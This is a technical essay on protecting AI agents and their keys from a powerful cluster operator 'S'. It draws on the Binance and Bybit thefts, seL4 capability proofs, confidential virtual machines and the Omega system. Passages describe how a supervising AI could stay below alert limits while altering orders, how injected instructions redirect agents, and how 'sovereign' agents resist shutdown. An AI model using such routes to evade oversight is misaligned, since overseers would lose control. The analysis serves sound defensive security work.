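In the first hours, observers disagreed about whether the thieves had the keys. Blockaid, a company that watches blockchains for thefts, concluded within minutes that a private key had leaked, according to FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026). Nobody could tell from the blockchain who was right, because a signature made with a stolen key passes the same check as one that the owner's machine makes at the thief's request.

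Azuma (2026), in *币安60亿美元惊天窃案流程全复盘*, gave two reasons for thinking that the thieves had taken over the signing system instead. One was that they sent a single wallet fifty signed authorisations, each for a different place in its sequence of transactions, as if they had to guess which would work. This is weaker evidence than Azuma suggests. Binance's own payments kept moving the sequence forward, so someone with a copy of the key would have had to guess too.

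Azuma's other reason is better. The thieves took funds from wallets on several blockchains at almost the same time, although these wallets use different keys and signature schemes. Control of one service that commands all the signing machines explains this more simply than a separate theft of each key. Soon after the theft, 龙's *币安惊魂夜* also reported Binance's statement that it had found no evidence of leaked private keys.

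Many firms keep their keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request without revealing it. Keys are very hard to copy out of an HSM, but anyone whose requests the device accepts can easily use them. An intruder did so in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites.

| | A thief with a copy of the key | A thief who can only submit requests |
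|---|---|---|
| When the thief can sign | At any time, from anywhere | Only while the signing service accepts the thief's requests |
| What limits the thief | Nothing on the owner's side | Any checks that the signing service makes |
| What the owner can see | Nothing, until someone uses a signature | A record of each request, if nobody has altered the log |
| How the owner can end it | Move everything to a new key | Cut off the thief's access |

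A thief who can only submit signing requests is less dangerous to an owner than one who has taken the keys, but the thieves at Binance still carried out the largest theft on record this way. S would be harder to deal with than they were, because if S runs the signing service, its access doesn't end and it controls both the checks and the log.

Even then, an HSM has one benefit. If the company dismisses S and gives the infrastructure to another operator, S can't keep a copy of the keys, so the new operator can go on using them without replacing every key and telling everyone who relies on them.

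### Splitting a key among several machines

Exchanges often also divide each key among several machines, a technique known as multiparty signing. Azuma assumes that an exchange of Binance's size combines this with HSMs and a policy engine, a program that checks each request against the company's rules. That is an inference from industry practice, but a reasonable one.

The method is easiest to see in a signature scheme named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. The private key is a number x. To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh random number k and computes a fingerprint e from the message, the public key and a public value derived from k. The main part of the signature is

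s = k + e·x (mod q)

where q is a large fixed number and "mod q" means taking the remainder after division by q. Now suppose three machines hold x₁, x₂ and x₃, which add up to x, and pick k₁, k₂ and k₃, which add up to k. Machine i computes sᵢ = kᵢ + e·xᵢ, and the three results add up to s:

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = (k₁ + k₂ + k₃) + e·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = k + e·x (mod q)

The machines have produced a normal signature without ever putting x together in one place. A thief who breaks into one or two of them can't work out x from the shares. (Practical versions add protections against machines that cheat, and Bitcoin and Ethereum mostly use another scheme, for which splitting the key takes more work.)

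The message enters this calculation only through e, and all three machines use the same e. The arithmetic works the same for a thief's message as for a customer's withdrawal. Splitting the key protects it against theft from any one machine, but not against misuse through a request that all three machines accept.

Requiring several machines to approve a request could give some protection if each machine checked requests against its own evidence. Suppose each of three machines would catch a fraudulent request nine times in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one fraudulent request in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all rely on one policy engine, and a thief controls that engine or the means of bypassing it, every fraudulent request gets through, even with thirty more machines.

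If the three machines are virtual machines on S's cluster, S can read x₁, x₂ and x₃ from their memory through the hypervisor and add them to get the key itself, which the thieves apparently never had. Multiparty signing protects against S only if at least one share is kept where S can't read it, by someone who checks requests against information that S didn't supply. People can hold shares too, as some do for the internet's root naming key, but Binance's wallets had to pay customers around the clock.

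### Fifty authorisations for one wallet

For most of the wallets, the thieves had the signing service approve ordinary transfers. Five wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes, and others sent 18,270 bitcoin. *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Tomlin, 2026) describes another method, which the thieves used on at least one Ethereum wallet. This method let them stop using the signing service for that wallet.

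The method relies on EIP-7702, a feature that Ethereum introduced in May 2025. It lets the owner of an ordinary account sign an authorisation that makes the account follow the rules of a chosen program. Owners use it, for example, to combine several steps into one. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-7702 Lets Wallets Group Actions With Signed Authorization* (2026) quotes Derek Chiang, founder of the wallet company ZeroDev, who points out that an attacker still needs the account's private key or a valid signature. The feature worked as designed. Its specification warns that the chosen program may gain broad access to the account, so wallets should examine such authorisations strictly.

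Each authorisation contains a nonce, which is the account's running count of transactions. Ethereum ignores the authorisation unless the nonce matches the count when it arrives. The wallet, known as Binance 14, paid customers constantly, so the thieves could not predict the count. At 20:20 they submitted fifty authorisations, with nonces from 18,914,775 to 18,914,824. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), Ethereum accepted the one with nonce 18,914,809 and ignored the other forty-nine.

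Three minutes and 24 seconds later, the thieves used their program to move about $2.53 billion in ether and 63 other kinds of token out of the wallet in one transaction. Ordinary transfers would have required a separate signature for each kind, giving Binance many more chances to notice.

The authorisation stays in force until the same key signs another one to cancel it, and moving to a new key doesn't cancel it. So the thieves still controlled the Binance 14 wallet after they had emptied it. They used it to take another 780 million of the digital dollar USDC, and then 43 million more, from a second account that only Binance 14 could control. Meanwhile, Binance's own operations kept sending money to Binance 14.

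Stopping withdrawals did not stop the loss because Binance's withdrawal process was only one way to move funds out of the wallets, and the thieves had bypassed it from the start. Once Ethereum had accepted the authorisation, they could bypass the signing service too. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

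Binance also had to build new procedures for revoking authorisations, which slowed its response, according to AsiaOne. Multiparty signing probably lengthened the delay. An engineer who held the whole key could have signed a cancellation on a separate computer within minutes, but a split key can sign only through a system built for the purpose. Binance's system was presumably designed to make payments rather than cancel authorisations, and an intruder had just been using it. A company that splits its keys therefore needs to build and rehearse its cancellation procedure before an emergency.

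A thirty-minute expiry, like the one Lampson and colleagues used, would not have saved the first $2.53 billion, which the thieves took in under four minutes, but it could have limited what they took later.

Tether, Circle and other issuers of digital dollars limited the damage by blocking the thieves' accounts from spending those tokens. The issuers can block any account, and they could still do so after the theft because this power did not depend on Binance's infrastructure. Nobody has that power over bitcoin or ether. Binance put the assets frozen or blocked at about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of its estimate of the total stolen.

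Binance's customers also went without service. On 6 November, Binance was still restoring withdrawals in phases and set a target of 13 November for six more tokens, according to Smith (2026) in *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens*.

### What Bybit's signers saw

Having a person approve every large transfer does not always prevent theft. Bybit, another exchange, had people doing that when it lost $1.46 billion in ether on 21 February 2025. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* attributes the loss to a malicious update to the interface, which made the theft look like a legitimate transaction.

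Several Bybit employees had to sign each transfer from the wallet, using a web page provided by Safe, a maker of wallet software. The attackers altered the page to show a routine transfer, but the data the employees signed replaced the program governing the wallet with one the attackers controlled. The employees kept their keys on separate hardware devices, which received the true data but displayed it in a form that hardly anyone can read, so the employees relied on the page.

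Requiring several signatures is supposed to help because one signer may notice what another has missed. At Bybit, the signers all saw the same false description. Several copies of one AI model would probably do no better as signers, since text that misled one copy would likely mislead the rest.

Safe was a separate company from Bybit, so having another company control the display isn't enough protection. Signers are safer if the device that holds the key also works out what the message will do and shows this on its own screen, a principle cryptographers call "what you see is what you sign". This is simple for a payment with one payee and one amount, but much harder for a message that runs a program, because the device would have to show what the program does.

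Bybit's signers approved a change in who controlled the wallet, believing it was a payment. Binance's service signed a similar change among thousands of payments. A signing device can treat payments and changes of control differently without analyzing either in much detail. It could sign payments up to a limit automatically, and refuse any message that gives someone else control of the account unless several people approve it through a separate procedure. But someone must update the device whenever a blockchain adds a new way to hand over control, as Ethereum did in 2025.

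### Putting the signer beyond S's reach

The small manufacturer would be in Binance's position if it kept agent A's signing key in its own office but left A running on S's cluster. An HSM in the office would stop S from copying the key, but if the HSM signed every order it received, S could spend the manufacturer's money as the thieves spent Binance's.

So the manufacturer also has to control the request path, meaning every step that decides which orders reach the key and on what conditions. The office device could keep its own supplier list and daily limit, which staff enter on its keypad. Orders within those rules would go through automatically. For a new supplier or an unusually large sum, the device would show the payee and amount on its own screen and wait for the accountant to press a button.

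The accountant can still reach the wrong answer when the screen is accurate. Suppose it correctly shows an order to pay €40,000 to a new supplier. The accountant looks for the invoice and finds one, but the invoices are stored on S's cluster, and S wrote this one. The accountant also needs evidence from outside the cluster, such as a copy the supplier sent directly to the office or a phone call to a number the office already had.

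The limit puts a rough ceiling on what S can take by false orders. If the device signs at most c euros a day without asking, and someone compares the bank statement with independent invoices every t days, the loss before anyone can notice is at most about c × t. With a daily limit of €5,000 and a monthly comparison, that is about €150,000. The ceiling holds only if the device also refuses to sign anything that hands over control, such as a letter to the bank naming a new public key for A, because S could then sign its own orders and bypass the limit.

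These precautions take up staff time and work against the reason for employing a bookkeeping agent. An accountant who has to confirm two hundred payments a day will soon press the button without reading. Binance could not have used this kind of approval for its everyday payments, because customers expect withdrawals in moments and Binance 14 alone had sent 18.9 million transactions. Its signing machines could instead have required proof from the customer for each withdrawal, such as a signature made on the customer's own phone. Customers would then need their own keys and a way to recover if they lost them.

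A supervisor that runs the cluster permanently would also have no need to hurry, unlike the human thieves. The thieves at Binance moved billions within minutes because they expected Binance to find them and lock them out, and the large transfers set off an internal alert. The supervisor could stay below every limit for months, and it might not steal money at all. Changing a delivery date in an order from B, or weakening a clause in a contract that C has drafted, would not trigger an alarm set for large payments.

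The office device also needs software, and whoever can update that software controls what the screen shows and which orders the device signs. If the manufacturer leaves the updates to S because S already maintains everything else, S controls the key again.

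## The seL4 kernel and who receives the first capabilities

The manufacturer's office device protects one key, but the rest of A's work stays on machines that S can change. A more thorough remedy would be an operating system in which no program, including S, has power merely because of its position. Capabilities, which Hardy favored over file permissions, are meant to make this possible. The most thoroughly verified kernel built on them is seL4, an open-source project that began in Sydney.

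### A kernel without a superuser

seL4 has no equivalent of the administrator account on Linux or Windows, which can open almost any file and stop almost any program. To have the kernel perform an operation on an object, a program must present a capability for that object with sufficient rights for the operation. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's inventors, concludes in the overview *seL4* that the kernel uses no ambient authority and is not prone to confused deputy attacks.

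seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only what has to run in the processor's privileged mode. It manages threads, memory mappings, messages between programs and interrupts. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs, each limited to the capabilities it holds. The kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, and this one is.

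Capabilities also control memory. Whoever holds a capability for a block of free memory can turn that memory into pages for data or into the records the kernel needs to run a new program. The holder can derive further capabilities, with equal or fewer rights, and give them to others. Revoking the original capability cancels all capabilities derived from it.

When the machine boots, seL4 keeps a little memory for itself and gives the first program, the root task, capabilities for all the rest. The root task creates the other programs and decides which capabilities each receives. It has no ambient authority, since it must present a capability for everything it does, but at boot it holds a capability for everything, so all the power is in one place.

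### S as the root task

Suppose the cluster's machines run seL4 and S is the root task. S sets aside pages for A's workspace, loads A's program and gives A capabilities for those pages, but keeps the originals. S can then map A's pages into its own memory and read the books. It can also map the gate's pages and overwrite the stored copy of A's public key. It can start a second program with A's capabilities, edit the audit log, or end A by revoking its memory. S has all five of its powers again, and the kernel approves each use because S presents a valid capability.

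The proofs about seL4 do not change this, but they show exactly where the protection stops.

### The proofs and the condition they depend on

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, a property called functional correctness. They described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of each operation, a detailed specification that a computer can run, and the C code. They proved that each lower level behaves only in ways that the level above it permits. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proof.

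The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof was 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into reusable tools. Checking the C code turned up 144 defects, mostly typos and misreadings of the specification, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since.

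A correct kernel might still enforce poor rules. Two years later, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two theorems about the rules themselves. They describe a policy P as a set of triples (x, r, y), each meaning that component x may have right r over y. The rights include Read, Write, Send and Receive, plus Everything, which stands for complete control. If the capabilities on the machine lie within P to begin with, then:

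- Integrity: when x calls the kernel, the call changes only what P allows x to change.
- Authority confinement: after the call, the capabilities on the machine still lie within P.

Because every call leaves the machine within P, the guarantee holds for any number of calls. These proofs are 10,500 lines long and took about ten person-months.

Neither theorem requires any knowledge of the program inside x. Sewell and colleagues had in mind a copy of Linux, with millions of lines that nobody could verify, but the theorems would apply equally to an AI model that nobody can analyse. They also don't rely on the model fearing dismissal or prosecution, so in this respect they carry over to an AI operator better than most safeguards designed for people.

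But P has to meet several conditions, and one of them decides the case of S:

(x, Everything, y) ∈ P ⇒ x = y

In words, x must not have complete control over any other component. Sewell and colleagues remark that there would otherwise be no point in separating the two. As root task, S has complete control over A, B, C and the gate, so the theorems don't apply to S's calls, though they still apply to A's. On this cluster, the proofs protect S from A and A from B, but not A from S.

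The paper's example contains a component with similar power. A terminal can connect to either of two networks with different security classifications, but information must not pass between the networks. An untrusted copy of Linux routes the traffic. Whenever the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager destroys that copy and starts a fresh one. The manager can reach both networks, so the theorems don't cover it, and someone has to verify its code separately. Such verification is feasible for a small program that does one job, but not for a large AI model.

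### A fixed and published distribution

The three principals could agree on a distribution of capabilities and publish it before the machine starts. seL4's developers have a language, capDL, for listing the capabilities that each component will receive. A small initialiser acts as the root task, reads the list, creates the components and gives them their listed capabilities. It then deletes its own capabilities and stops.

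S receives memory of its own and a share in two pages through which it deals with A. A writes to page p and S can only read it. S writes to page q and A can only read that one. S's dealings with A then come down to four triples:

(A, Write, p), (S, Read, p), (S, Write, q), (A, Read, q)

When A needs help with a folder, it copies the folder to p. S puts its corrections on q, and A decides whether to use them. S holds no capability for A's workspace, so the request-gated rule no longer needs a gate program. The integrity theorem now applies to S as well, so no request S makes to the kernel can change A's own memory. S can't get around this by working with C, because one policy can constrain all the components at once, provided that none controls another.

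If A could directly lend S a temporary capability for the folder, which may seem less clumsy than copying, the theorems of Sewell and colleagues would no longer separate A from S. seL4 allows programs to send capabilities in messages, but the theorems treat any two programs with such a channel as a single component, because the sender could put a capability into the receiver's store and could then remove capabilities from it.

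Integrity covers only writing. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved the corresponding result for information flow, so S can learn about A only what the policy permits. This guarantee requires the agents to run in time slots set in advance. Otherwise S could judge how busy A is from the processor time A leaves unused. Until June 2026 the slots were part of the kernel and stayed fixed while the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains much of the proof, then added a verified way to load several schedules and switch between them.

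The theorems don't restrict what S writes on q. If A is a language model, S might write text there that causes A to copy the whole ledger to p. The theorems would still hold, because A would be using its own capabilities.

The arrangement also stops S from being a useful operator. S can't repair A, restart it when it hangs or give it more memory, and neither can anyone else without rebooting the machine with a new distribution. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, also fixes its modules and their connections in advance. Heiser justifies this for embedded systems, such as those in vehicles, on the ground that their needs don't change suddenly. That reasoning doesn't apply to a cluster, whose needs do change suddenly.

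A compromise would be to keep running a small root task written by someone other than S. It would accept only a few commands from S, such as stopping A, restarting A from an approved copy, or adding memory from a reserve. Like the router manager, it could be small enough to verify. S could still stop A's work but could not read or alter it.

### Assumptions and gaps

All of this depends on parts of the machine that the proofs assume are correct. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and working hardware that nobody has tampered with. The confidentiality proof also excludes timing channels, through which one program learns about another by measuring how long things take.

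The assumption about devices matters most for S. Network cards, disk controllers and graphics processors, on which AI models usually run, can access memory without passing through the processor's checks. If S runs the driver for such a device, it may be able to have the device write into A's pages or the kernel. The proofs therefore assume that these devices are absent or behave properly, so someone must verify their drivers. Many machines have an IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can reach, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* records that none of the verified versions takes it into account.

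The extent of the proofs also varies with the processor:

| Processor | Proved | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit x86, the usual choice for servers | Functional correctness | Integrity, confidentiality, use as a hypervisor |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, including use as a hypervisor | Correct initial distribution, on which work has begun |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Use as a hypervisor, correct initial distribution |
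| 32-bit Arm, on one development board | All of these, including correct initial distribution | Use as a hypervisor |

Proofcraft completed the 64-bit Arm security proofs only in August 2026. An important part of that work for a cluster was the extension to virtual processors, which Barry (2026) described at the seL4 summit in September. A virtual processor's contents can stay in the hardware when the kernel switches between guest systems. The proofs still cover only one processor core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules a version for several cores, with a separate copy of the kernel on each, for the third quarter of 2028.

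Some of these assumptions have already failed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), published in July, describes a fault that let any component with capabilities for free memory crash even verified 32-bit Arm versions of the kernel. The proofs did not rule this out because they assume that the kernel handles the processor's cache correctly. The same release fixed a worse fault in an unverified x86 version that let a guest system and the program managing it together run their own code inside the kernel. A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, and the Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting several of the problems. These faults don't contradict the theorems, but one fault is enough for an attacker, whether or not the proofs cover the code containing it.

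### *Gaming the Future*

Some writers want cooperation among AIs in general to rest on foundations of this kind. In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) presents an updated edition of a book written with Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller, a co-author of *Capability Myths Demolished*. The three want people and AIs with different goals to cooperate voluntarily, which requires that nobody can take what others have. A strong enough force can break any physical wall, but they think computers are different because perfect boundaries between programs are easy to make. If so, a very capable AI would be no better than a simple one at forging a capability. The book is connected to seL4 through Heiser, who led the computer security session of its reading group, as Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Cyber Threats* records.

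This is a good argument for putting boundaries between A, B and C, whose principals compete and have no reason to trust one another, but it is incomplete for S. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, an earlier paper also by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, begins with James Madison's remark that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. On the cluster, S is in the government's position. seL4 lets S control the agents no matter who hands out the first capabilities, but it constrains S only if someone else hands them out. Voluntary cooperation therefore requires an earlier agreement on how to distribute those capabilities, which two competing manufacturers and a law firm may find hard to reach.

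### Clusters, updates and the boot image

Hardly any large clusters run on seL4. Heiser lists drones, national security systems and the electric cars that NIO has sold since 2024 as examples of its use. Building on the kernel is difficult because it comes without a file system, network software or device drivers. Neutrality, where Heiser is chief scientist, is developing Atoll, a cloud platform built on seL4. Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025) includes a compromised management system among the threats that Atoll must withstand, and S would be the management system. Neutrality planned several industrial pilots for 2026. But it also notes in its slides that outside the largest cloud companies nearly all spending on servers goes to x86 machines, where the proofs are weakest, and that seL4 "is not the (only) root of trust", since the firmware and the network card matter too.

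Another objection is that every update to the kernel puts its correctness in doubt again. Klein and colleagues found that the work of updating the proof depends on how much a change disturbs the rest of the kernel. Adjusting the proof for one simple new operation took less than a week. Another change affected under 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions throughout the proof.

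AI is reducing the effort such work takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A small separate program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. S could therefore write both a patch and its proof, and the outside approver's computer could check them and sign the release at any hour.

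This would shorten some outages while the approver is asleep, but probably not the most urgent ones. A person would still have to read any change to the specification. As Klein and colleagues observe, verified code no longer needs fixes for programming errors. Both critical faults fixed in July 2026 were in code that was either assumed correct in the proofs or not covered by them, so a proof checker could not have verified the repairs.

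The most basic objection is that S can make itself the root task if it prepares the boot image, the file from which the machine starts. That file contains both the kernel and the list of first capabilities, so S can change the list without altering the verified kernel, and every theorem about the kernel would remain true. A machine that checks signatures at boot will reject the altered file only if S can neither use nor replace the root key, so whoever holds that key decides who receives the first capabilities.

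## Confidential virtual machines and the attempt to exclude the hypervisor

S could alter the boot image unnoticed because the manufacturer cannot see from its own office what S's machines have loaded. Many server processors can now provide a signed statement of the software that a virtual machine started with. They also encrypt the virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it. AMD sells this combination as SEV-SNP and Intel sells it as TDX. Engineers call a virtual machine with this protection a confidential virtual machine. The broader term trusted execution environment (TEE) covers any part of a chip that is meant to keep out even the machine's operator.

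In these designs, whoever controls the lowest layer can still override the layers above it. AMD and Intel have added a layer of their own circuits and firmware beneath the hypervisor, and that layer protects the virtual machine.

### How the processor keeps the hypervisor out

The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's data under a separate key before sending it to the memory chips. The data is readable inside the processor while a program works on it. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026), who wrote the post during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that the keys stay in registers that no software can read, whatever its privileges. The hypervisor still allocates memory, but if S copied a page of A's books, it would get only ciphertext.

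Encryption alone would not stop S from interfering. S could overwrite a page with an old copy, or change which page A finds at a given address, and A would carry on with the wrong figures. AMD's processors therefore keep a Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. If the hypervisor tries to write to one of A's pages, the processor checks the table and blocks the write. *Mior* (2026), an ETH Zurich study of the table, describes it as protecting integrity while encryption provides confidentiality.

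Intel's TDX instead encrypts the tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical ones, as *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes. Only the TDX module, a piece of trusted firmware, may change those tables, so the hypervisor has to request the change from the module whenever it gives the virtual machine another page.

Both designs also take a launch measurement, a fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial contents. On request, the hardware signs a report containing that fingerprint, using a key that the chip's maker has certified. This report is the attestation that A's principal needs.

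### One session, from report to secret

Suppose the manufacturer keeps A's books encrypted on S's disks and holds the decryption key in its office. It wants to release the key only to a genuine confidential machine running A's program. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, set out a protocol for this kind of exchange. Slightly simplified, it goes as follows for A:

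1. The office computer picks a random number n and sends it to A's machine over S's network.
2. A's machine picks a secret number a and computes gᵃ mod p, where g and p are public numbers. It hands n and a fingerprint of gᵃ to the processor.
3. The processor adds the launch measurement, its firmware versions and the machine's settings, and signs all of this as a report.
4. The office computer checks that the signature leads back to the chip's maker, that n is the number it sent, that the measurement is the expected one, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off. It also checks that the fingerprint matches the gᵃ it received.
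5. The office computer picks its own secret b and sends back gᵇ. Both sides can now compute gᵃᵇ, which serves as a shared key.
6. The office computer encrypts the key to the books with gᵃᵇ and sends it. A's machine decrypts the books and starts work.

S carries all of these messages. It sees gᵃ and gᵇ, but nobody knows a practical way to compute gᵃᵇ from them. If S replaces gᵃ with a value of its own, the fingerprint in the signed report no longer matches. S can't reuse an old report either, because it contains an old n.

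If any check fails, the office sends nothing. Unlike the gate, the office computer is out of S's reach.

The manufacturer has to know which measurement to expect. The measurement is a fingerprint of the image and doesn't show what its programs do. If S built the image for A's machine, S could include a program that sends S the books, and the report would still be accurate. The manufacturer, or someone it trusts, therefore needs to build the image from source code and compute the measurement independently.

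The measurement must also cover everything that affects the program's behavior. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed gaps in the measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. For example, if the measurement leaves out a setting that turns on remote logging, S can turn logging on without changing the fingerprint.

The manufacturer also may not know which machine it has reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines these reports with the usual encryption for web connections. An attacker can divert a connection from a genuine machine to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented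 this. The protocol establishes what software is running but not where. S could therefore try to steer the manufacturer to a machine whose protection it has already broken. The manufacturer could accept only particular chips, but then someone other than S would have to keep track of them.

### Graphics processors

A is an AI model, so most of its computation probably happens on a graphics processor (GPU). The main processor's encryption doesn't cover the GPU's separate memory. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own signing key and attestation reports.

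In the design by Bodea and colleagues, software inside the confidential machine checks the GPU's report before using it. The software and the GPU then agree on keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU rejects any request from outside this channel, including those from the hypervisor. A fingerprint of the GPU's report also goes into the main report at step 2, so the manufacturer can check both.

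The manufacturer now depends on two chip makers instead of one. A large model also needs several GPUs, and the protection has to cover every GPU and every connection between them.

### What happens to S's five powers

S can no longer read A's memory directly, but it can still learn a good deal about what A is doing. The hypervisor decides when A runs and where its pages are, and it can observe which pages A uses. Researchers built a tool called TDXRay that traces the memory accesses of Intel's confidential virtual machines down to the small blocks in which a processor fetches data. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes such techniques as already known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. It advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on the data. That is feasible for an encryption routine but hardly for a whole bookkeeping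 agent. If A's software handles overdue invoices with one piece of code and paid invoices with another, S could count the overdue ones without decrypting any.

S also can no longer alter A's memory, so it can't log in by changing the result of a password check. But S still runs the disks and the network. Encryption protects the files A wrote and the messages from parties whose keys A knows. A supplier's ordinary email has no such protection, and S can change the account number in it before A reads it. S can also restart A from last week's copy of its disk.

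Impersonating A becomes much harder if A's signing key exists only inside the confidential machine. S could still start two genuine copies of A. Both would have the right measurement, so both would get the office's key if the office released it automatically to any machine that passed the checks. S could then show each copy a different half of the mail, or have both pay the same invoice. The office can prevent this by releasing the key to one machine at a time and asking a person to confirm each restart, although S controls how often A needs restarting.

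S keeps its full power to withhold resources. The principals benefit because S, unlike on an ordinary cluster, can pause a misbehaving agent without being able to read its memory. But an investigator can't read that memory either, unless someone has built in a way to do so beforehand.

S can't edit a log that A keeps in encrypted memory and on encrypted disks, but it can delete the log or return an older copy. S can also rewrite the log of what the hypervisor did, because that log is outside the protected machine.

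### Omega

The threat models of the permission layers Trinity and PunkGo leave out the host's operator. Bodea and colleagues treat that operator as the main adversary in their system, Omega. They assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the device drivers, the network, the storage and the scheduler. Omega's TCB consists of the confidential hardware and Omega's own software, and excludes the cloud's control plane.

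Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them with privilege levels that SEV-SNP provides inside it. It doesn't give each agent its own machine because each one takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware supports only around 500 per server. A small monitor runs at the highest privilege level. The platform runs below it and includes an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their messages against the user's policy. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level.

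| | One container per agent | One ordinary virtual machine per agent | One confidential virtual machine per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's time per turn of an agent's work | 36% longer | 7% longer | 5–20% shorter |
| Omega's time to start an agent | 3.3 times as long | 65 times faster | 181 times faster |
| Omega's memory use with many agents | 1.54 GiB more | 5.7 times less | 10.6 times less |

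According to the paper's introduction, Omega matches the performance of deployments without this protection. The paper's measurements show this is roughly true compared with virtual machines but not with containers. Checking the platform, the model and the agent took about 25 seconds in total, though Omega can reuse most of those results. Checking each request and its answer then adds about a fifth of a second.

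Bodea and colleagues also tested the policies against hidden instructions, such as one telling a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. The policies cut the share of attacks that led to a forbidden action from 98 per cent to zero, although for one of the five kinds of attack that result depends on the user refusing to confirm the action. The best of the three models made the right tool call 99 per cent of the time in normal conditions and 71 per cent with hidden instructions present, and the policies raised that only to 81 per cent.

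The prototype lacked the privilege levels and the trusted boot procedure, so Bodea and colleagues measured Omega without them. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time. I see no reason to doubt the estimate, but the tests did not measure how well the levels would hold against an agent trying to escape. The platform runs on Linux and the orchestrator is written in Python, which makes a far larger TCB than seL4. A and B work for competitors, so their principals might reasonably pay for separate machines.

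A program called Tamarin proved that a user who accepts Omega's report shares a secret key with a genuine copy of Omega, and that an attacker on the network doesn't know the key. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are correct. Omega is not designed to prevent physical attacks, side channels such as the one TDXRay uses, or denial of service.

Omega's orchestrator has many of the powers S has lost. If the company let S write new releases of the orchestrator, S would be beneath the agents again. The principals could notice this only by comparing each new measurement with one they had approved.

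### Agents that hold their own keys

Keeping the operator out can go too far. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) ask who can decisively intervene when a system has to stop or change. On an ordinary cloud, the provider can switch off the machine. Hu and Rong describe AI agents for which no single party can decisively intervene.

Hu and Rong's clearest example is Spore.fun, where agents keep their private keys in protected hardware on a network of independently owned computers. Each agent issues its own digital tokens, controls its own assets, and can create further agents. According to Hu and Rong, even the developers can't access an agent's keys or shut it down after launch.

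They call this condition sovereignty, meaning only that no single party can override the agent. It comes in degrees and depends on the infrastructure rather than on how clever the agent is. Protected hardware isn't enough, because S can still stop a confidential virtual machine on its own cluster, whereas an agent with money and many possible hosts can move when one of them turns it off. Several parties acting together could still intervene, and the agent will stop if it can't pay for computing.

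I think Hu and Rong overstate how well the hardware keeps the hosts out. Anyone who owns a computer on such a network can open its case, and the chipmakers don't promise to protect against that. So the person best placed to take over a sovereign agent may be a stranger with some electronics skill, while a court would not know whom to order.

The danger is milder on S's cluster. Suppose A's machine holds the only copy of the key that the manufacturer's bank accepts. If A starts paying false invoices, S can stop it, but then nobody can repair A or sign the payments that are due. The manufacturer should keep a second key that the bank accepts, and a way to replace A's key without A's help.

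Before the software starts, the principals can also build in a way to intervene later. For example, A's program could accept a command to open its memory to an investigator if both the manufacturer and an outside auditor had signed the command. Because the command is part of the measured program, anyone can check that it exists and who may use it. Hu and Rong ask for research into infrastructure that resists arbitrary override but allows legitimate intervention under specified conditions, and this would be a small example.

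### Attacks with a small circuit board

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server and modest equipment can defeat these protections. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory and DDR5 is the current one. SGX is Intel's older design, which protects a single program instead of a virtual machine.

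| Attack | Cost of parts | Servers affected | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity of memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Secrecy of memory |
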